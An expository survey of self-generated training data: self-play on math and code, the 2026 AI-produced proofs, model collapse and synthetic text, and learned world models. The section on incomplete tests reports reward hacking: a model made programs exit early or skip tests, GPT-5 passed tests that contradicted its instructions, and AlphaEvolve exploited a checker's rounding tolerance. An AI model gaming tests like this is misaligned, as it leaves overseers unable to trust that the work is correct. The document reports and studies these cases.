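This training included no mathematics practice, so the model probably did not learn much new mathematics from it. It was one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on trillions of words' worth of text and code. The new training seems to have taught it to reason more carefully with what it had already learned. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a related Qwen model on mathematics problems and gave rewards at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some of the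 gain from self-set problems may therefore come from a habit that almost any further training would have brought out in Qwen models.

In 2025, Chengsong Huang and colleagues tried a similar loop, called R-Zero, without a checker. It generates mathematics problems and treats the solver's most common answer to each as correct. The model improved at first, but the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder.

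In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (ICML 2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues ask when a model keeps learning in such a loop. They point out that the proposer and the solver are not opponents in a zero-sum game, so the loop is not guaranteed to approach perfect play. They see the loop as a way for a model to generate its own training data, which helps only as long as the data contain structure the model can still learn. They measure that structure with epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues developed for learners with limited computing power.

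A solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 92% of cases, leaving nothing to compare. With a success rate of 50%, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time.

Even well-chosen problems may not be enough. Liu and colleagues argue that the model's capacity has to grow from round to round, through a larger network or more time to think, because a fixed model eventually learns all it can from the problems it can set. They also want the improved solver to make the proposer and the checker better, because otherwise the solver ends up strong at whatever was easy to check and weak elsewhere. The learnable structure they measured in the three kinds of programming task varied substantially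 between rounds instead of growing steadily.

Their last requirement is outside information. AlphaZero needed none once it had the rules, so this requirement probably matters less for pure mathematics than for general knowledge. SPICE, a 2025 method from Bo Liu and colleagues, shows one way to add such information. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver must answer without seeing the document.

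### How programs exploit incomplete tests

The rules of a programming language determine exactly what a program does, but not whether that is what somebody wanted. Programmers usually judge that by running a suite of tests, each of which compares the program's output for one input with the right answer.

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, but it passes 760 such tests only about once in 2,000 tries. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues found this problem in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark with fewer than ten tests per problem. When they added about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88% to 76%, because some of the programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

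These errors were mostly accidental. Training a model against a test suite is worse, because it reinforces anything that passes. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model they were training on coding tasks had found two tricks, which it then used across many tasks. One made the program quit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. More tests would not have helped, because both tricks worked regardless of how many there were.

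*ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025), measures how often models cheat to pass coding tests. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an honest solution must fail and any pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version based on real software projects. Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also removed feedback that helps with honest work.

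Mathematicians have had the same trouble with checkers they wrote themselves. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs that search for mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points. In 2025, Terence Tao described using it with three colleagues to search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Their checker allowed for a tiny rounding error when comparing distances. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same spot, which made the differences between distances small enough for the checker to accept. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, which closes this loophole.

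This is also model exploitation, but the error is in the score instead of in the predicted next state. A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers the inputs that tests miss, but somebody still has to write the specification correctly.

### The open problems solved in 2026

In 2025, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known results for 23 of 67 mathematics problems and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The results of late 2026 are much larger advances.

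On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, the kind of result that a search through many candidates might find. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took an average of about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

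Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted by problem and found that 42% had a complete Lean proof. A paper can come with Lean code that leaves its main theorem unchecked. Buzzard counted about 38 cases out of 290 in which the code does not even state that theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in commutative algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

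OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, which lets a proof checker catch mistakes, such as sign errors, that a tired reader might miss.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking is a rough measure of importance, because papers mention some problems only because they are easy to state, but a change this large doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

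The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a simple estimate. The hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on a single line, where their real part is 1/2, and this limits the error to roughly the square root of *x*. AI systems approached it in stages:

| 2026 | Result | What it established |
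| --- | --- | --- |
| August | A research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a partial result | At least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from 41.6% |
| October | OpenAI's model excluded part of the region where zeros could lie | No zero has a real part above 7/8 |
| November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude | All the zeros are on the line |

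There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If we ignore smaller factors, the error in the estimate could be as large as about 10²¹ under the October theorem, but only about 10¹² under the November theorem.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, without a human-readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The checkers addressed the worry that the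 proof might exploit a bug in Lean.

Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says that a colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models.

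None of these theorems required a new measurement, as expected in a field whose facts all follow from known axioms. But these systems had learned from human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. Torres cites a number theorist's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Like the human games that trained the first AlphaGo, those earlier theorems contain answers that people had already computed. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, starting from a simpler setting, as MoveTheNeedle.news describes in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). We don't know how much longer the work would have taken without the earlier mathematics and this guidance, because nobody ran the comparison.

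### Translating claims and choosing questions

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this mistake at once, but mistakes are harder to spot in a long statement. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

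AI has made the rest of the translation much faster. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, estimates that it took roughly 20 working years of human effort. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. But a formal proof may take a different route from the written one. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. Even if the Lean proof is correct, it gives readers no reason to trust the written argument.

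Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof raise a related concern in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They are optimistic about AI but expect a hasty, careless effort to do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a library is especially harmful because it affects every later theorem that uses it.

Axioms also do not determine which questions are worth asking. Every correct sum of two 20-digit numbers is a theorem, which gives about 10⁴⁰ theorems that nobody wants. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were open problems that mathematicians had already judged interesting. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. A program might partly replace mathematicians' judgement by looking for theorems that shorten many other proofs, which it could measure using mathematics alone, but this would not show which theorems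 an engineer needs. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also cannot establish how well they describe real water under extreme conditions; that requires laboratory experiments.

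## Experiments with synthetic text for language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written, which records much of what people have observed. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text, quadruples every year. Developers can use the extra computation to go over the same text more often, to train several models on it, or to have a model write synthetic text. But training on a model's own output can destroy information, and this danger got most of the early attention.

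### How a chain of models loses information

Suppose each model in a chain fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to 100 numbers. The first model computes the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100 real measurements, then generates 100 new numbers from the fitted curve. The second model fits its curve to those numbers alone, generates 100 more, and so on.

Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the curve that makes the data most probable. Its variance estimate is slightly too small on average because distances are measured from the sample mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected estimate from *n* samples as (n−1)/n times the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100,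 or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Yet Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually less than 1. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. After 100 generations, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left, while the average across chains stays at 100% because the variance grew in a few of them. With the maximum likelihood estimate, a typical chain has about 13% left.

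Larger samples slow the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives an example in which the models estimate only the mean, and the spread stays fixed at 1. With 100 samples per generation, the typical error of the mean grows from 0.1 to 1 over 100 generations. If generation *t* instead produces 100*t*² samples, the typical error never exceeds about 0.16, though the hundredth generation has to produce a million samples. Here computation preserves the information from the first 100 measurements, but it can't be relied on to bring the error below the original 0.1.

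When each language model in a series is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare words disappear first. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied this process in models that learn only how often each word occurs. By their formulas, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original text almost certainly survives 100 generations, while a word that occurs ten times has only about an 18% chance of surviving that long.

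Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degeneration model collapse. They tested it on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million adjustable parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage of 64 tokens with another 64, and trained the next generation on the output. Training on the real articles had cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, which means that its uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 115 equally likely options to 34. Perplexity rose again in the generations trained only on synthetic text, and by the fifth generation the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

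### Adding synthetic text to human text

The worst of these results came from chains that discarded the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with new data in each generation and keeping both. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written and which stood in for real data. Each generation produced a new data set of the same size. Test error rose in every chain that replaced its data, and stayed level or fell in every chain that accumulated it. When the replacing chains were given as much text as the accumulating ones, all of it synthetic, error still rose, but more slowly.

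They also proved a version of this for linear models, which shows where the difference comes from. If each generation replaces the data, it adds as much error as the first fit did, so the error after 100 generations is 100 times the original. If the synthetic set grows in proportion to the generation number *i*, generation *i* adds only 1/*i* as much, and the total after 100 generations is about 5.2 times the original error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the pool, so generation *i* adds 1/*i*² as much, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error.

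Accumulation worked less well for images. Models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse, and eventually stopped generating details such as glasses.

For the bell curve, Turgeman and Tirer prove that accumulating data keeps the expected variance at or above 1 − 2/*n* of the original, where *n* is the number of real measurements. With 100 real measurements that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacing the data. But the estimates converge on the true curve only if new real measurements keep arriving. Any fixed share of real data in each batch is eventually enough, even if nobody can tell which items are real, but convergence can be extremely slow. When the real share *r* is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls roughly as *t*^(−2*r*) over *t* rounds, so with 1% real data, halving it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many rounds. Recognising and removing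 the generated items would therefore help a lot.

Much of the later argument was about what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Wikipedia experiment, where perplexity peaked and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

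Even for the bell curve, the result depends on the definition. The average distance from the original curve across chains grows without limit, but *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in almost every individual chain the distance settles at a finite value, because the mean stops moving once there is hardly any variance left.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in large models, because synthetic text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it, and training sets are growing larger and better. They do expect models to lose some rare content, and they say nobody knows how much. That seems a fair reading of the experiments, but it shows only that synthetic text need not do much harm, not that it helps.

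### Training harder on the same text

The simplest way to use extra computation is to train on the same data repeatedly. The first few passes help, but then the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the value of repeated data as falling towards zero after a few passes. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly corrupted text, overfit much less, probably because the text is corrupted differently on each pass.

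Kim and colleagues tested how far they could lower a language model's loss by improving its training on only 200 million tokens of web text. They measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, on unseen web text. The usual method reached 3.75 with the best number of passes over the data and model size. They then improved this method in two ways.

Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, let larger models keep improving on the same text instead of overfitting. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the customary one. Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and document order, and averaged their predictions (an ensemble). They suggest that this works because each model picks up different patterns. An ensemble of three models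 with 300 million parameters each did better than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would.

The table converts these gains into the amount of text that the usual method would need for the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Text the usual method would need | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 418 million tokens (2.09 times) | Trained model |
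| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 458 million (2.29 times) | Extrapolation |
| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 750 million (3.75 times) | Trained models |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 1.03 billion (5.17 times) | Extrapolation |

Going by the reported settings, training the five-model ensemble took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as a single pass over the same text with a model of the most economical size, about 10 million parameters. The savings held up at all four data sizes tested, but the largest was 1.6 billion tokens, far less than the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.

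Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, since every model has to make a prediction. Distillation avoids this by training a single student model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the human text. A student of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models of that size.

Text generated by a model can even improve a new model of the same size. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on both the generated text and the original tokens. The loss fell from 3.57 to about 3.43. The procedure is close to the one that makes successive models worse, in which each trains on the previous model's output, but here the human text stays in the training data.

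Kim and colleagues also tried a practical case, further training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Averaging the predictions of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens gave a score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One model trained once on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold data saving, which is probably too high because a smaller batch size alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get that improvement.

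### Rephrased text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures

A model can also make synthetic text by rewriting a human document as, say, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of web text, 200 million tokens in 164,000 documents. They had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rephrase every document up to 32 times, then trained 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of the original and rephrased text, tuning its proportions and the number of passes.

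| Synthetic text, 32 pieces per document | Data saving | Gain on three question-answering tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate rephrasings | 1.48 times | 5 points |
| All rephrasings of a document joined to the original | 1.64 times | 6 points |
| Original with added explanations of how each part leads to the next | 1.80 times | 9 points |

The baseline model was already well regularised, so these savings are in addition to some of the earlier ones. With separate rephrasings, about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens made 200 million human tokens as effective as 300 million, and the gain had almost stopped growing by then. With the longer documents, the models could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting, which seems to explain much of the advantage of those documents.

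When human text is plentiful, the best mixtures contain less synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, trained more than a thousand models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator. The best share of high-quality rephrasings was consistently about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. Synthetic textbooks were less useful, and small runs often did best when textbooks made up less than 5% of the mixture. Rephrasings alone were worse than ordinary web text.

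That study treated synthetic text as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include its cost. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and rewriting takes about four, two to read the original and two to write the new version. The total is therefore

6ND + 4N_r RD,

where N is the size of the model in training, N_r the size of the rewriter, D the number of training tokens and R the share of them that are rewrites. If the two models are the same size, rewriting everything adds two thirds to the cost of training.

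With rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best share of rewritten data for general text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. The 32% figure was predicted from much smaller runs and then checked by training a model with 22 billion parameters. For a model that large, rewriting added less than 2% to the computation. The model's error was 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on human text. This result counts against a projection by Zeyu Qin and colleagues, made earlier in 2026, that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

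### Which gains need only computation

Synthetic text can gain new content from a stronger teacher model, a filter or checker, or outside documents. Most studies use at least one of these, so it is hard to tell how much computation achieves alone.

The teacher's contribution is clearest in mathematics and code, since SmolLM2's 11 trillion training tokens included large collections of both. At the largest budget, Roberts and colleagues found that training only on SmolLM2's rewrites, instead of only on human web text, cut the error from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. They suggest that the models learned these subjects more easily from SmolLM2 than from the web text. Much of this gain therefore comes indirectly from other human text, through SmolLM2's training.

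The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary rephrasing helps mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. The Llama 3.1 generator had seen roughly 75,000 times as much text as the models that learned from its rephrasings. Kim and colleagues argue that the rephrasings do more than pass on its knowledge, since models five times larger, and so closer to the generator in ability, gained even more. But larger models may just be better at absorbing what the generator knows. Studies that varied the rewriter's size give stronger evidence that rephrasing helps in other ways. According to Roberts and colleagues, Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion, and in 2025 that the benefit levelled off at around 3 billion. If rewrites helped mainly by passing on knowledge, larger rewriters should have kept doing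 better.

A filter adds information by choosing which texts to keep. Keeping one text out of eight adds at most three bits per text kept. Computation supplies those bits when a proof checker or a test run makes the choice, but they come from outside when human readers or a stronger model make it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a different filter, which detects machine-written text in the training data. This filter can preserve the influence of human text but can't add new human text.

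Outside documents can help even when they have little to do with the subject. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a model can train on scarce text, such as text in a less common language, many more times if general text makes up the rest of the mixture. The general text keeps the model from overfitting, but this approach still depends on text that people wrote.

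The savings in text from strong weight decay and ensembles came entirely from computation. The models in those experiments were trained on only the 200 million tokens, yet did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 and 3.75 times as much text. The gains from distilling an ensemble, or distilling a model into a copy of itself, also came from computation alone. However, distilling a model into its copy seems mostly to be a way to get the benefit of an ensemble with less compute. In their 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues estimated that an unlimited ensemble of such copies would reach a loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for an unlimited ensemble of ordinary models. Rephrasing lowered that limit by at least 0.12, so it added something that an ensemble could not get from the original text, perhaps from the generator's much larger training set.

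Roberts and colleagues came closest to testing rephrasing without a teacher. They trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of web text, then had each one rewrite that text to train a new model of the same size. At every size, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best result from repeating the originals. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a training budget equal to three passes over the text to 71% with one equal to 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but helped with question answering only above six passes.

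The test had a little outside help. The rewriters learned to follow instructions from 1,000 documents (7 million tokens) that a stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten, and people had chosen the four styles, such as tutorials and tables. This help added little new knowledge compared with the 5 billion tokens, but it may have taught the rewriters which forms are useful. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of rewriting. Models trained only on the originals began to overfit after three passes, while the heavily regularised models in the 2025 experiments did best with 8 to 16, though on a smaller data set. Computation alone would probably produce part of the gain from rewriting, but nobody has measured how much.

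None of this violates the data processing inequality, because an ordinary training run leaves much of the structure in its text unlearned. More human text would still help a great deal. Extrapolating from their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues estimated that with unlimited computation, the loss would be 3.17 for 200 million tokens and about 1.9 for unlimited text (perplexities of 24 and 7). These are rough estimates for one family of methods, and rephrasing might lower the first. By the same extrapolation, halving the gap between the two losses would take about 19 times as much human text.

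## Experiments with learned world models

A world model learns to predict what each action will lead to in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace. It learns from recordings of that environment, much as a language model learns from text, and becomes a simulator that nobody had to write by hand. An agent can practise in this simulator as AlphaZero practises against itself, but the simulator's rules come from limited observations and contain errors.

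A typical world model has three parts, all neural networks trained on recorded observations, actions and rewards:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state.
2. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the earlier ones and the chosen action. Training moves this prediction towards the encoding of the image that really came next.
3. A reward network predicts the reward in each latent state.

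To simulate more than one step, the program feeds the dynamics network's predictions back into the network. An agent can use the simulator for planning, by comparing possible sequences of actions before each move. Another use is imagination training, in which a policy trains on simulated experience and later acts without searching.

### From Dyna to MuZero

Timor and colleagues trace imagination training back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its value estimates and its model, then updates the value estimates further using steps that the model generates. In an example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent looking for the shortest way through a maze needed about 25 trips when it learned from real steps alone, but only three when it added 50 simulated steps after each real one.

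The textbook also shows how Dyna can fail. In another maze, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned a longer route. The agent's model still has a wall there, so the agent keeps planning around the old route, and more planning makes it less likely to explore and find the shortcut. The agent is then limited by missing information about the maze, which planning with the old model can't provide.

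Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, limits the damage from model errors by keeping simulated sequences short. Each sequence starts from a state that the agent reached in the real environment. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, its predictions still match the world on 95% of the probability after five steps, but on only 37% after 100. MBPO also trains several models and switches between them at random, so the policy can't rely on the errors of any one. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after 3 million.

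DeepMind's MuZero (2019) applied AlphaZero's search to a learned model. The model predicts only the three quantities used in the search (the reward, the value of the position and the probability of each move), not what the board or screen will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though its search had no access to the rules beyond the current position.

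MuZero showed that a program can learn a game's rules well enough to plan with them, but it still needed to practise in an exact simulator, where it played millions of games. The simulator supplied the legal moves, updated the board and determined the winner, and MuZero trained its model on the results. On Atari video games, MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play.

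### Learning Atari games from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how much an agent can learn from little experience. It allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates to 1.85 hours of play. MuZero used 50,000 times as much. On the benchmark's scale, random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark along with SimPLe, a program that trained its policy inside a learned video model and averaged 33%.

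Most of the later results below come from a comparison in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which also introduced the ensemble method in the table. The developers of EfficientZero V2 reported its scores themselves.

| Program | How it uses the recorded play | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | Imagination training | 112% | 47% |
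| STORM | Imagination training | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | Imagination training | 146% | 37% |
| BBF | Repeated training of one large network, without a world model | 225% | 92% |
| Ensemble method (August 2026) | Repeated training of several networks, without a world model | 180% | 105% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Search in a learned model, as in MuZero | 243% | 129% |

The means are much higher than the medians because programs far exceed the human score in a few easy games. EfficientZero V2 has the highest mean and median. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) also reports that the program beat DreamerV3 by a large margin in several other domains, with budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 steps.

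BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster") came close to EfficientZero V2's mean without simulating any games, so a world model is only one way to get more out of the same observations. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) measured how much BBF improves with extra computation. They trained five copies of its network on the same two hours of play and averaged the copies' value estimates. The average over the middle half of the scores rose from 84% to 96%, with about eight times as much computation. A single network of about the same total size used 14 times as much computation but scored only 72%, probably because it overfitted. Ensembles also worked better than a single larger model when language models were trained on a fixed amount of text.

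### Policies that exploit a learned model

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured model exploitation directly. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 steps. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained policies entirely inside it. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

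| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At low temperatures, the policies learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. They survived almost to the end in the model, but in the real game they did slightly worse than random play, which lasts 210 steps. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such tricks unreliable, so the policies had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the model harder than the game and a worse place to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature, because scores inside the model were highest where the real scores were lowest.

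More recent agents avoid much of this trouble by returning to the real game throughout training, as Dyna does. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy is trained without returning to the game. They trained five agents in the usual way, then trained a new policy from scratch inside each agent's finished world model. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

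| World model | Original agent's score in the real game | New policy's score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the models' generated videos, the ball sometimes vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle. As in Pong, the new policies did worse in most other games. For each of the four models that Lu and colleagues tested on all 26 Atari games, scores dropped in at least 22. These scores don't show whether the policies exploited errors in the model or the model was too inaccurate for a policy to learn the game from it. But they do show that an agent's strong play is little evidence that its world model is accurate.

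Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents use their models mainly to generate variations on recent real experience. When the policy changes, it reaches new situations in the real game, and the new recordings correct the model there. To test this, they stopped updating the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Two of the five agents got clearly worse and a third got slightly worse, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

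Part of the problem is that the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can leave it out with little increase in average image error. Jiang described this weakness of distance-based training. Lu and colleagues trained new models on one fixed recording of 100,000 steps, giving extra weight to errors around the ball. Scores improved from −9.6 to −1.0 for policies trained inside the DIAMOND model and from −19.2 to −13.4 for those trained inside DreamerV3's. These gains came from the same recording, using someone's knowledge that the ball mattered.

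### Dreamer 4 and the recorded Minecraft games

Danijar Hafner has developed the Dreamer programs with colleagues since 2019. The first three alternated between gathering their own experience and training on outcomes predicted by their learned world models. In 2022, a version of Dreamer taught a real four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, with no simulator other than its learned model. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 1,400 hours of its own play, using simplified commands for crafting tools.

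In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 the same goal but didn't let it play the game while learning. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse movements and key presses. Training had three phases.

1. World model training. One network learned to compress the video frames, and a second learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues added noise to the frames during training, so that the second network would later tolerate small flaws in its own predictions.
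2. Imitation. They extended the network to predict the player's next action and the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The rewards came from events logged in the recordings.
3. Imagination training. The policy started from recorded moments and acted inside the world model, which no longer changed. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It also penalised the policy for departing from the imitated behaviour, as Diplodocus's training did in Diplomacy.

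Hafner and colleagues then tested the policy in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. The policy started each episode in a new world with no tools. To get a diamond, a player has to make a wooden, stone and iron pickaxe in turn. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find one.

| Agent | Made a stone pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Got a diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
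| VPT, from OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
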